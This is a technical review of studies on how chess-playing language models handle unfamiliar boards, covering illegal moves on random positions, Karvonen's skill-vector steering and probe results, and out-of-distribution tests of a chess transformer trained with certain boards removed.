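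The researchers point out that illegal moves become more common on random boards even without check. GPT-4o's rate in positions without check rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on random boards, far more than chance would explain. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the strongest GPT configuration they tested, made no illegal moves in 483 such positions after random moves and two in 230 on random boards. If two errors fell at random among those 713 positions, both would land on random boards about one time in ten, so there is hardly any evidence that unfamiliar boards lead this configuration to make illegal moves when nobody is in check.

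GPT-5 with minimal reasoning falls in between. In the set reached by random moves, it made illegal moves in 64.7% of the positions with check and 27.5% of the others. If 54% of the positions in that set had contained a check, its overall rate would have been about 48% instead of 29%. Its rate on the random boards was around 65%, so roughly half of the rise is associated with the extra checks. This estimate is uncertain because the 64.7% figure comes from only 17 positions.

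### Checks on ordinary boards

Those 17 positions are also the best argument against explaining everything by check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning answered all 17 legally. If it failed as often there as on random boards with check, the chance of 17 legal answers would be 0.781^17, or about 1.5%. So the checks on random boards are probably harder for it. Standardisation treats all checks as equal, so it can't show why.

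Unfamiliarity could be the reason, but random placement also produces harder checks. The validity test in python-chess accepts most boards on which two pieces give check at once, and a player in double check must move the king, because no other move can deal with both attackers. By the same rough estimate as above, perhaps one in five checks on random boards is double. Double checks are rare in play because they usually require a piece to give check while uncovering a check from another piece behind it. Enemy pieces may also attack most of the squares around a king in the middle of an open board. Comparing the illegal-move rates for single and double checks would be an easy way to find out how much double checks matter.

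A more basic objection to the correction is that getting out of check is one of the rules of chess, so a player who ignores a check has failed to apply the rules. Removing these failures from the count doesn't make the player better. Pleiss and colleagues write that much of the rise in illegal moves reflects the models' inability to recognise a check or answer it legally.

That is a fair criticism of the models, but it doesn't show whether they rely on memory. If a model mishandles checks equally often on familiar and unfamiliar boards, it has a general weakness in applying the rules, and it will make more errors on a test set with more checks. Evidence for the memory explanation would be that the same model handles equally difficult checks better in familiar positions. The well-known set contains only two positions with check, which is far too few to test this.

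### Is legality equally hard in every position?

The argument from illegal moves depends on Pleiss and colleagues' claim that working out whether a move is legal is no harder on their random boards. But working out legality takes more steps when a king is in check. The documentation of python-chess distinguishes legal moves from pseudo-legal ones, which obey the movement rules but may leave or put the mover's own king in check. The library normally lists the pseudo-legal moves and drops those that expose the king. If the king is already in check, its source code uses a separate routine that finds the checking pieces and lists the squares to which the king can step out of their lines. The routine adds captures and blocks by other pieces only if there is a single attacker, then tests whether each candidate move leaves the king safe.

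A player who skips these steps will make many more illegal moves on some boards than on others. Suppose a player knows how all the pieces move but never looks at its own king. Most of its moves will be legal when the king is not in check, but when the king is in check on a random board, perhaps 4 of 40 pseudo-legal moves are legal, so about 90% of its choices will break the rules. Like the hypothetical player in the earlier example, it would do far worse on the random boards whether or not they were familiar.

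In positions from ordinary games, a model's errors also depend on whether the king is in check. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model from scratch on 200,000 games written as lists of moves. They gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of a game it had not seen and the square of the piece that moved next, and it had to predict where that piece went. Leaving aside other kinds of error, the model's move left its king in check in 8 of 53 cases (15%) when the king was already in check, and in 4 of 936 cases (0.4%) when it was not.

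None of these positions came from random placement, so the claim that legality is equally hard everywhere is wrong, at least for that model. The model was tiny by current standards and had to reconstruct the board from the moves, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to GPT-5. But the random boards show the same kind of difference between positions with and without check.

Another result by Toshniwal and colleagues gives the memory explanation some support. When they named a random piece that could legally move, instead of the one the player had moved, the model's move left its king in check in 18 of the 53 cases where the king was already in check and 31 of the 915 where it was not. The games were the same, but the requests were less like the training data. One explanation they offer is that the model imitated how players avoid check without learning a general procedure. But this comparison,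 too, changed more than familiarity, because the model had to move the king much more often, which carries a higher risk of stepping into check, and some of the randomly chosen pieces had no sensible move.

More training data reduced some errors more than others. As the number of training games rose from 15,000 to 200,000, moves that the piece could never make fell from 168 to 1 per 1,000 prompts, while moves that left the king in check fell only from 40 to 12. To avoid leaving the king in check, a model has to combine the locations of several pieces. Such errors are not inevitable on strange boards. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* reports that a 270-million-parameter model trained only on chess consistently made legal moves in novel configurations.

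### Unusual lines of text

Random placement also produces unusual FEN lines, which may be harder for the models to process. Language models usually split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. A run such as `pppppppp` may well become one or two tokens, while a row from a random board, such as `2p1R1n1`, probably takes more.

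Random placement changes the mix of characters in the text but leaves its average length about the same. The board part of the starting position takes 43 characters, and a board with 19 pieces scattered at random also takes about 43 on average. The starting position has 32 letters and long repeated runs, while a random board has about 19 letters mixed with 17 digits.

Other parts of the FEN line may also look odd. Clearing the board in python-chess removes all castling rights, gives White the move and resets the move counters. If the generator kept these defaults, each random board's FEN line ended with the counters for the first move of a game, although a dozen pieces were missing. This mismatch doesn't affect which moves are legal, but it could mislead a model that has learned to associate those counters with a full board.

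Pleiss and colleagues can't measure how much of the drop comes from the odd FEN text, but their separate results for boards with and without check limit how much it could explain for one model. Random boards have equally odd FEN lines with or without check, yet GPT-5 with moderate reasoning moved legally on 228 of the 230 boards without check, so it must have read most of them well enough. The other models may have had more trouble, since with little or no reasoning they couldn't copy out the board square by square before answering.

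### Scattered pawns and hanging pieces

In most games, pawns form chains and shield the king, but random placement doesn't preserve these structures. If four pawns land on random columns, at least two share a column 59% of the time. Each side has a roughly even chance of having a pawn one step from promotion, and either king may stand in the middle of the board.

The filter may also have reduced the number of pawns. A pawn placed on a random square lands on the first or last row one time in four, and python-chess then rejects the board. Unless the program keeps pawns off those rows from the start, each additional pawn lowers a board's chance of passing by a quarter, which would reduce the average from 3.6 pawns per side to about 3.0. Other pieces would become slightly more common, and total material would rise by only about half a pawn. That change is too small for readers to tell from the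 published averages whether this happened.

A random board also has many pieces that can be captured without loss. Like the king, any other piece has an estimated even chance of being under attack, and its own side defends it about half the time. So roughly a quarter of the pieces, about four on a typical board, are attacked and undefended. Few random boards are quiescent, because the next capture will usually change the material balance. Pav warns that counting material is misleading in positions that are not quiescent.

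Chess players distinguish tactics, which means calculating concrete moves and replies, from strategy, which concerns long-term plans. Tactics decide most random boards because so many captures are available. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it as a deliberate choice. They argue that positions that reward strategy almost always resemble known games, so a model could rely on memory to play them, whereas a chaotic board forces it to calculate.

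Such boards are therefore useful for testing calculation, but less suitable for comparison with openings, where a player can do well by following a general plan. A model that calculates badly would do worse on the random boards even if it had seen many like them. Testing well-known tactical positions, such as famous puzzles, would have helped to separate the effect of weak calculation from that of unfamiliarity.

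### What a centipawn means on a lopsided board

The three sets also differ in how evenly matched the two sides are. On random boards, the program draws each side's pieces separately, so the difference in material has a standard deviation of about 6.7 pawns. One side is ahead by at least a rook on roughly half of these boards and by at least a queen on about a fifth. Material is almost exactly equal in the well-known positions.

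Unbalanced positions affect centipawn loss. A player who is far ahead may choose a safe but slow move, drop from +1,400 to +900 and still win easily, although the move counts as a loss of 500. In a balanced opening, a loss of 500 would be a disastrous blunder. A player who is already losing badly can lose fewer additional centipawns, especially as Pleiss and colleagues score checkmate as only 1,000. But an illegal move counts as a loss of the full 1,000, however hopeless the position.

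The random boards as a group have far more lopsided material than the other boards, and averaging over 500 boards can't remove that difference. The researchers concede that unequal material can inflate or deflate the loss, but they expect such effects to average out. Averaging would cancel only the random differences between boards within a set.

In *Trapped in the Past?*, Pleiss and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty by dividing each model's average loss on legal moves by that of a player who picks legal moves at random. On well-known positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as the random player, while on random boards no model did better than random. If moves lose more on random boards for every player, the division should largely correct for that.

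One weakness of the correction is that a random mover's losses measure how bad the average legal move is, not how hard it is to find a good one. Two positions might each have one good move and nineteen that lose 500 centipawns, so a random mover would lose 475 on average in both. But the good move might be an obvious capture in one position and, in the other, a quiet move that works only because of what happens four moves later.

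The comparison is also weak because the two averages cover different boards. A model's average includes only the boards on which it moved legally, while the random mover's includes every board because it picks from a list of legal moves. GPT-3.5 gave legal moves in algebraic notation on 28 of the 230 random boards without check and on only 2 of the 270 with check. The random mover's average therefore includes many boards where check leaves few legal moves, sometimes only one, which guarantees zero loss. These boards are almost absent from GPT-3.5's average, which could make GPT-3.5 look worse than it is. A fairer comparison would use the random mover's loss on the 30 boards where GPT-3.5 moved legally.

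The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a very strong engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, giving it two seconds per position. Its average loss ranged from 3.91 to 53.73 centipawns across the sets, so the sets differ in difficulty even for an engine that knows the rules and calculates well.

Lc0's range of 50 centipawns is small compared with the rise of nearly 800 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But the proportional changes are similar, since Lc0's highest loss is about 14 times its lowest and GPT-5's is about 15 times its lowest. The right comparison depends on whether difficulty adds to a player's loss or multiplies it, and the data don't show which.

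Lc0 is also an imperfect baseline because it learned by playing against itself, so randomly filled boards are unfamiliar to it too. Part of the variation may come from Stockfish and Lc0 judging won positions differently. Lc0 considers only legal moves, so its performance doesn't measure how hard it is to find a legal move.

### Answers that ran out of tokens

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the token limit before finishing its answer on 40% of the random boards. Its illegal-move rate was 72.0% with these answers included and 54.3% without them, so nearly all the unfinished answers must have been counted as illegal moves.

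An unfinished answer is a failure at the task, but it doesn't show that the model would have broken the rules. Dropping these boards would bias the result, because the model probably wrote most about the boards it found hardest. The true rate of illegal moves is between about 33%, if every unfinished answer would have ended in a legal move, and about 73%, if none would have. A higher token limit would have narrowed this range, and until someone runs that test, Claude's result is hard to compare with those of the other models.

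### What the researchers concede about cause

Pleiss and colleagues describe their study as observational and do not claim to have isolated the effect of familiarity. They note that their three sets also differ in, among other things, material, pawn structure, phase of the game, number of legal moves and tactical character.

They argue that chess makes it impossible to control for these differences. A position does not appear in human games because its structure is unusual, so no position could be as improbable as a random board and still look like a common opening.

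Check, material and the number of legal moves are easy to control separately, though controlling for every structural difference at once may well be impossible. The program could reject boards with check, or the researchers could compare the random boards with ordinary positions that have equally few pieces. They could also use new positions from recent games, which would be less extreme than random boards but structurally normal, and which a model could not have memorised from training data collected earlier.

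The researchers interpret the illegal moves as evidence that the models fail to apply the rules robustly in unfamiliar positions, but they say this does not prove that their test fully separates memorisation from generalisation.

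## A chess model that starts from random opening moves

A language model trained only on records of human games learns to predict the players' next move, which may not be the best one. If the earlier moves look like a beginner's, an accurate prediction is another beginner's move. A generated input can therefore lower a model's score by resembling inputs that are usually followed by weak answers, even if the model could have given a better one.

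### Twenty random moves against Stockfish

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models from scratch on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Each game was a line of text beginning with something like `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`, and the models learned to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them no rules or board, yet more than 99% of their moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of their games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

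The models then played Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, which has an Elo rating of roughly 1,300. Over 5,000 games from the normal starting position, the 16-layer model scored 69.6%, counting a draw as half a win. Over another 5,000 games that began with 20 randomly chosen moves, it scored 16.7%. The 8-layer model fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 20 moves are the total or the number per side. If they are the total, the boards resemble the intermediate set of Pleiss and colleagues.

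### Why a good predictor might play badly

The models may have memorised common patterns and failed without them. Karvonen proposed another explanation in a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. People who open a game with random-looking moves are probably weak players, so a model that predicts human games well should continue with legal but weak moves.

Suppose that in one position, 80% of strong players and 30% of weak players would capture an undefended rook, while 10% of strong players and 50% of weak players would make a particular blunder. If the earlier moves are equally typical of both groups, an accurate predictor gives the capture a probability of 55% and the blunder 30%. If the earlier moves make it 99% likely that the player is weak, the capture falls to 30.5% and the blunder rises to 49.6%. A model that always plays the most likely move would then switch from the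 capture to the blunder, even though its estimates of how each group plays the position have not changed.

Karvonen compares this to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that would answer a question about how to "sporgle a morgle" with more nonsense. On the internet, a nonsense question is more likely to be followed by a playful answer than by a correction. GPT-3 could also respond that such questions were nonsense if the prompt encouraged that response.

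In *Chessformer* (2026), a model predicted human moves more accurately when its input included the preceding positions, and the gain was largest for low-rated players. The paper suggests that the earlier positions help because they contain information about the player.

### Reading skill from the model's activations

Karvonen used a linear probe to test whether his models estimated skill. After each layer, these models represent the text so far as 512 numbers, called activations. The probe is a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the activations for "low skill" and another for "high skill", then chooses the label with the larger sum. Training the probe changes only its own weights, not the chess model's.

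The probe used activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify White as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer model. The same kind of probe reached only 69.3% on a model with random weights, so training on chess made a player's skill much easier to read from the activations.

Karvonen then applied the probe to 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. The explanation predicts this result, but the probe had only two possible outputs and had never been trained on such games, so the percentage doesn't show how weak a player the model was imitating. It also doesn't show that the model's skill estimate affected its moves, since a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

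### Adding a skill vector

A direct test is to change the estimate and see whether the play changes. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by high-skill players and over 2,000 by low-skill players, again from turns 25 to 35, and subtracted the second average from the first. The resulting list of 512 differences is the skill vector. While the model played, he multiplied the vector by a scale factor and added it to the activations:

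new activations = old activations + scale × skill vector

Karvonen did this in several layers and at every character of the game record. Subtracting the vector should make the model play like a weaker player. A vector that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the model output random characters, so he kept to settings at which at least 98% of moves stayed legal.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
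|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After random moves, adding the vector raised the larger model's score to 2.6 times its previous level and doubled the smaller model's. It helped far less from the normal start. Karvonen thinks normal games left little room for improvement because the players in the training data had an average rating of 1,690, above the models' own strength, so imitating an average player didn't limit the models' play.

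### How much of the drop came back

The share of the drop that the vector recovered is the gain on random starts divided by the original loss:

16 layers: (43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7) = 26.5 / 52.9 = 50%

8 layers: (31.3 − 15.7) / (49.6 − 15.7) = 15.6 / 33.9 = 46%

These percentages measure how much of the lost score this particular vector restores. They don't show that half the drop comes from imitation and half from poor generalisation.

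Imitation could account for a larger part of the drop, because adding one fixed list of numbers is a crude way to change what a model imitates. Karvonen also built a vector from the weights of the probe. In the smaller model, this vector raised the score on random starts only to 24.7%, which recovers 27% of the drop instead of 46%. The model and the kind of starting position were the same, so the difference reflects the method, and a better method might recover more than either vector did.

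The part caused by imitation could also be smaller. The vector helped a little in normal games too, so some of its benefit may have nothing to do with random moves. Adding the vector in both conditions shrinks the gap between normal and random starts by 45% for the larger model, from 52.9 to 29.1 points, and by 31% for the smaller one, from 33.9 to 23.5.

The vector may also contain more than skill. By turn 25, games between strong players differ from games between weak players in the positions on the board as well as in the quality of the moves. Adding the vector might therefore partly offset how unusual a random position is, whichever player the model is imitating. Karvonen reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size. Subtracting the skill vector made the models worse, so its direction matters, but that doesn't show which difference between the two groups of games is responsible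 for the vector's effect.

Karvonen reported the best result from the settings he tried, which slightly favours the vector. But chance moves a score over 5,000 games by only about a point either way, so picking the best of several settings can't explain a gain of 26 points. He says it is hard to tell whether the rest of the drop comes from a failure to generalise or from ability that his vector didn't bring out.

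### Do random starts level out skill?

On a discussion forum, a reader of Karvonen's work raised another possibility. Random moves might leave one side far ahead before the real game begins, which would push any two players towards equal scores. Karvonen, posting as karvonenadam, tested this by having Stockfish play weaker settings of itself, with 5,000 games per condition. The table gives the stronger setting's score, with a margin of error of about one point.

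| Random moves at the start | Level 2 against level 0 | Level 15 against level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 77.9% | 67.5% |

Twenty random moves increased the stronger side's advantage in one pairing and did not reduce it in the other. Karvonen was unsure how to interpret these results. The stronger side always played White, and moving first may be a bigger advantage in a random position than in a normal one.

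Levelling pulls scores towards 50%, so it couldn't have produced the original drop. The larger model fell from 69.6% to well below 50%, and the smaller model lost 34 points from a score that was already close to 50%.

Stockfish searches through possible replies even at its weakest level, while Karvonen's models choose a move without searching. If random moves leave many pieces open to capture, the resulting positions may favour players that search. The control can't reveal this effect because it compares two settings of Stockfish, and both search. A fairer control would be a player that neither searches nor imitates people.

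### A repeat with a smaller drop

The drop also depends on how the model was trained and on the opponent. *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* describes two 50-million-parameter models trained on Lichess games. One is a transformer like Karvonen's, and the other uses Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at all of it. After 20 random opening moves, the transformer's score fell from 71.2% to 42.4% and the Mamba model's from 74.9% to 45.6%. The transformer lost 40% of its normal score, compared with 76% for Karvonen's larger model.

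The project's author credits cleaner data and the use of human games instead of Stockfish games. The second reason can't be right for this comparison, because the models in Karvonen's paper also learned from human games, taken from Lichess. A more interesting difference is that White won every game in the new training data, so whenever White played poor early moves, it later recovered. If the model imitates what usually comes next, this should make it less likely to keep playing badly as White. But the new model also played against a weak version of Lc0 instead of Stockfish, so the two drops aren't directly comparable.

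The project also inserted ten random moves at different stages of the game. They did more damage at the start than later. This could be because the model imitates the quality of the preceding play, which is competent when the random moves come later. But a model that has played normally for 20 moves may also have built up a lead before the random moves begin.

The author also tried to steer these models by adding the difference between average activations in won and lost games during play, with mixed results: it helped slightly in some conditions. This doesn't closely replicate Karvonen's test, because a vector built from game results may represent who is winning more than who is skilled. Still, the large effect of Karvonen's skill vector has been shown in only one pair of models.

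### Weak play with the knowledge still there

A model that imitates weak players might represent the board less accurately, or it might represent the board just as well and choose a worse move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared these possibilities in Maia-2, a model that predicts human moves from a position and the players' ratings. Because the rating is a separate input, they could change it while keeping the board and the model's weights the same.

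They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and switches once, at some higher rating, to the best move. They then trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a knight is pinned to its king or an enemy piece has more attackers than defenders. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy. Accuracy barely changed with the rating, and its standard deviation across the 11 rating levels averaged 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

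Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's final activations into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of its parameters. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of positions in which the model chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating, the share at the lowest ratings was still 80.0%. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so their activations must already have contained the information needed for the better moves.

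The 82.8% doesn't mean that Maia-2 at a low rating could play that well in ordinary games. Jiao and colleagues selected positions that the model solves at its highest rating. They also trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts, on positions where the best move deals with that concept. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, a layer can improve a lot just by learning to favour captures on e5. Layers tested on positions for other concepts did worse than the original model at all but the lowest ratings, which suggests that much of the improvement depended on matching the layer to the concept in the position.

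A second method amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without changing the weights. It raised accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features, a kind of control that Karvonen's experiment lacked, raised it only to 16.3%.

None of these positions came from random play, so the study doesn't show why Karvonen's models did badly. But it makes his explanation more plausible, because it shows that a chess model can play much worse while its internal description of the board stays almost the same. That description covers only the current position, and Jiao and colleagues did not test whether the ability to plan several moves ahead also survives.

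### Which systems can be affected

This bias requires a system that learned to imitate answers of varying quality, and an input that contains clues about which quality to expect. Karvonen's models meet both conditions. Maia-2 meets the first, but it receives the expected level as a rating and doesn't see the earlier moves, so only the current position could suggest a weaker player.

Further training can change what a model imitates. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Karvonen's larger model on the games of individual grandmasters. Every copy became stronger in games from the normal start. Testing these copies after random openings would help show how much of the drop comes from learning from weak players, though the further training may also have taught them more about chess.

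Stockfish can't be affected in this way, because it doesn't predict what a person would play, and neither does a model trained on an engine's evaluations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested such a model in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The model's rating was 2,054 in normal chess and 1,539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point gap is only a rough measure of the drop. Because the model had no weak human play to imitate, something else must have caused the drop.

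A task with exactly one right answer also removes the problem. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, gave models a list of moves and asked for the exact position after each one. Every move leads to one definite position, however weak or strong the player, so there is no level of skill to imitate. They trained the models on human games and tested them on both human games and games of random legal moves, matched in length. Results on human games had largely levelled off at 18 million parameters, while the random games still separated better designs from worse ones at about 43 million. Random play can therefore expose real failures to apply the rules.

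Chat models such as those Pleiss and colleagues tested are harder to classify. They start as text predictors, but developers then train them to give useful answers, and the study's prompt asked for the best move without showing earlier ones. In *ChessArena* (2025), where general-purpose language models play chess, including or omitting the earlier moves changed the performance measures by only 1% to 5%. This suggests that such models depend little on the game record, but the test didn't begin with random moves.

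For those models, imitating weak players could help explain the rise in centipawn loss, but it explains illegal moves poorly. Lichess games contain only legal moves, so even a perfect imitation of the site's weakest player would obey the rules. Web text contains some faulty game records, which a general-purpose model might have learned from, but nobody has shown that a strange board makes a model imitate them.

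## A chess model whose training data are known

For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Anna Mészáros, Patrik Reizinger and Ferenc Huszár trained their own chess model. They first deleted certain kinds of board from the training data, so they could be sure that the model had never been trained on those kinds.

### Deleting boards before training

They started from ChessBench, a public dataset that Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues built for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. It holds about 528 million different positions from ten million Lichess games. Each position is labelled with the move that Stockfish rated highest after spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move.

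Mészáros and colleagues deleted every board on which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. In standard chess, only promotion can produce such boards. These boards made up 0.43% of the data, a little over two million boards. The filter depends only on the current position, so a promoted queen stays in the data if the original queen has already been captured. The model could still learn how promotion works from such cases.

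The model is a transformer with 270 million parameters. It takes a position in FEN as input and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. The researchers took the most probable move as its answer, even if it was illegal. An ordinary position has about 30 legal moves, so a random pick from the 1,968 would be legal less than 2% of the time.

### From promoted queens to fifteen knights

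The researchers tested the model on two familiar sets, one of Lichess puzzles and one of other positions from games, and on six sets of boards it could not have seen. The Chess960 set has 959 boards, and each of the other seven sets has 1,000.

The unfamiliar boards closest to the training data are puzzles with surplus pieces or same-coloured bishops. The next closest are two sets of ordinary game positions, one with surplus pieces and one with same-coloured bishops. All of these boards come from games played by people, so their pawns and kings stand where play put them.

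In Chess960, Black's shuffled pieces mirror White's. The king must stand between the rooks, and the bishops must be on squares of opposite colours. Another set drops both conditions, which raises the number of possible arrangements from 960 to 5,040.

A generator makes the most extreme boards by placing the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights at random, with White to move and the black king not in check. In a legal game, White could have at most ten knights, two original and eight promoted. The paper's example board has four rooks and fifteen knights, which with the king makes 20 white pieces, four more than White has at the start. It therefore can't be reached in a legal game and fails python-chess's validity checks.

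Top-K accuracy is the share of boards on which the model's move is among Stockfish's K best.

| Test set | Legal moves | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Surplus pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 37.1% | 43.1% |
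| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 66.4% | 88.8% |
| All starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 66.0% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 13.8% |

### Where the illegal moves come from

The model moved legally on all 2,000 familiar boards and on at least 96% of the boards in every unfamiliar set except the one with the knights. It made illegal moves on 9.8% of the boards in that set, still a lower rate than the GPT models had on randomly filled boards.

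On the unfamiliar puzzles, the model made four illegal moves, each with a pinned piece, which can't move without exposing its own king. One of these, a queen move, would have been checkmate if it had been legal. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the model usually handled pins correctly.

Surplus pieces raised the number of illegal moves to 28 in 1,000. Extra queens give more checks and take away escape squares, so these boards might simply be harder. The paper doesn't separate positions with and without check, but it reports how many boards had at least three, five and ten legal moves. The side to move had only one or two legal moves on 181 of the boards with surplus pieces and on 45 of the 2,000 familiar boards.

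If a shortage of legal moves explained all 28 errors, and they all fell on those 181 boards, the error rate there would be 15%. At that rate, the chance of 45 legal answers on the familiar boards would be about one in 2,000. The shortage is therefore not enough to explain the errors, and something else about the surplus pieces made the model worse.

The starting positions are a weaker test of the rules than their legal-move rates suggest. All 16 pawn moves are legal from every one of them, so a program that always moved the d-pawn two squares would score 100%. By the paper's count, the model's first move in Chess960 was a pawn move on 851 of the 959 boards and a legal knight move on another 74. The other 34 moves were illegal and were almost certainly attempts to move something other than a pawn. If so, 31% of the model's 108 non-pawn moves were illegal. It may have been trying to move pieces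 from the squares where they stand in a normal game.

Check can't explain the illegal moves on the boards full of knights, because Black has only a king, so White is never in check and has no pinned pieces. A knight or rook move is legal if it follows the movement rule and doesn't run into another piece. The model still failed on about one board in ten. It may have had trouble with the strange pieces or with the number of white pieces in the way, and no familiar set has boards this crowded with knights.

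Comparing the model with a second copy trained on the full dataset, using the same test boards, would have shown how much the deleted boards mattered. Ruoss and colleagues trained a similar model without deleting anything. It made legal moves in 99.5% of ordinary test positions, but they did not report results separately for boards with surplus pieces.

### How often a guess would match Stockfish

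A shuffled starting position allows at most 20 moves, 16 by pawns and up to four by knights. Mészáros and colleagues point out that the model and Stockfish rarely open by moving a pawn only one square, which leaves about 12 plausible moves. If Stockfish's ten best moves are all among those 12, a player who picks one of the 12 at random will choose a top-ten move 10/12 of the time, or 83%. The model's rates of 88.8% and 84.6% are only slightly higher.

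The estimate is rough because Stockfish's first choice was a one-square pawn move on 85 of the 959 Chess960 boards, so some of its ten best moves must fall outside the 12. A player who chose at random among all 20 legal moves would pick a top-ten move only half the time. But learning to prefer two-square pawn moves takes very little knowledge of chess.

The same calculation for the knight boards needs an estimate of the number of legal moves. Take nine knights and three rooks, the middle of both ranges. A knight attacks 5.25 squares on average, and White's own pieces occupy about a fifth of them, which leaves 4.2 moves per knight. A rook has about 7.5 moves on a board this full, and the king about 5:

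9 × 4.2 + 3 × 7.5 + 5 ≈ 65

With 65 legal moves, a random move has a 10/65 chance, or about 15%, of being among Stockfish's ten best. The number of legal moves ranges from about 40 with the fewest knights and rooks to about 80 with the most.

| | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts, random choice among 12 moves | 8% | 25% | 42% | 83% |
| Chess960 starts, model | 22.7% | 52.2% | 66.4% | 88.8% |
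| All starts, model | 22.8% | 49.9% | 66.0% | 84.6% |
| Knight boards, random choice among 65 moves | 1.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| Knight boards, model | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 13.8% |

On the starting positions, the model is well above chance when the list is short. Part of this comes from habit, since always moving the d-pawn two squares would match Stockfish's first choice on 15.6% of the Chess960 boards. A player who made each move as often as the model did, but ignored the board, would match Stockfish's first choice about 12% of the time. The model's match rate of 22.7% is clearly higher, so it adapts its opening move to the arrangement of the pieces.

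On the knight boards, the model's moves are no better than random legal ones by this measure. Illegal moves count as misses, so a player that made a random legal move 90.2% of the time and an illegal move otherwise would choose a top-ten move on about 13.9% of boards. The model did so on 13.8%. Mészáros and colleagues call this the only case in which the model failed to adapt its strategy.

That failure may matter little for winning. With so many extra pieces, White wins after almost any sensible move, and Stockfish's ranking mostly separates quick wins from slower ones. The model had little chance to learn this distinction, because Ruoss and colleagues gave every move in ChessBench that led to a forced checkmate the same value, however long the mate took, and chose arbitrarily between tied moves. Playing these boards out against Stockfish would test whether the model can win them.

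### Puzzles, late positions and openings

The model's top-1 accuracy is 67.7% on unfamiliar puzzles, 30.5% on boards with surplus pieces and 22.7% on Chess960 starts. These sets differ in how many good moves a position has, so the figures don't show that accuracy declines steadily with distance from the training data.

Lichess selects puzzles in which only one move is good at every turn, unless several give checkmate, so strong players should choose the same move. Stockfish, searching 20 half-moves deep, found the first move of the solution in 99.2% of the unfamiliar puzzles. On 100 familiar game positions, it matched only 63% of the ChessBench labels, which came from an earlier version of Stockfish given less time. Compared with that 63%, the model's 56.3% on familiar positions looks strong. Two strong players might agree even less in openings, where several moves are about equally good,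 but the paper doesn't make this comparison for the starting positions.

The grader's settings also matter more when a position has several good moves. As Stockfish's search depth rose from 10 to 20 half-moves, the model's agreement with it rose from 42% to 57% on 100 familiar positions but stayed at about 68% on the puzzles.

Late positions cause a different problem because many of them have so few legal moves. Of the 1,000 boards with surplus pieces, 181 have one or two legal moves, 166 have three or four, 110 have five to nine and 543 have ten or more. A random legal move matches Stockfish's choice at least half the time on the boards with one or two moves, at least a quarter of the time on those with three or four, and at least a ninth of the time on those with five to nine:

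(181 × 1/2 + 166 × 1/4 + 110 × 1/9) / 1,000 ≈ 14%

The boards with ten or more moves would add a little to this. The same calculation gives at least 16% for same-coloured bishops but 3% for familiar game positions. A random player would therefore do better on the unfamiliar boards, but the model did much worse on them.

Boards with few moves also explain why the model's accuracy on surplus pieces drops from 39.5% for the top three moves to 37.1% for the top five, although every move in the top three should also be in the top five. When computing top-K accuracy, the researchers leave out boards with fewer than K legal moves because Stockfish can't list K moves for them. The top-5 average therefore excludes boards with three or four legal moves, on which nearly any legal move is in the top three. In a separate check on the 545 boards for which Stockfish could list ten moves, accuracy rose as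 expected, from about 26% to 31% and then 44%.

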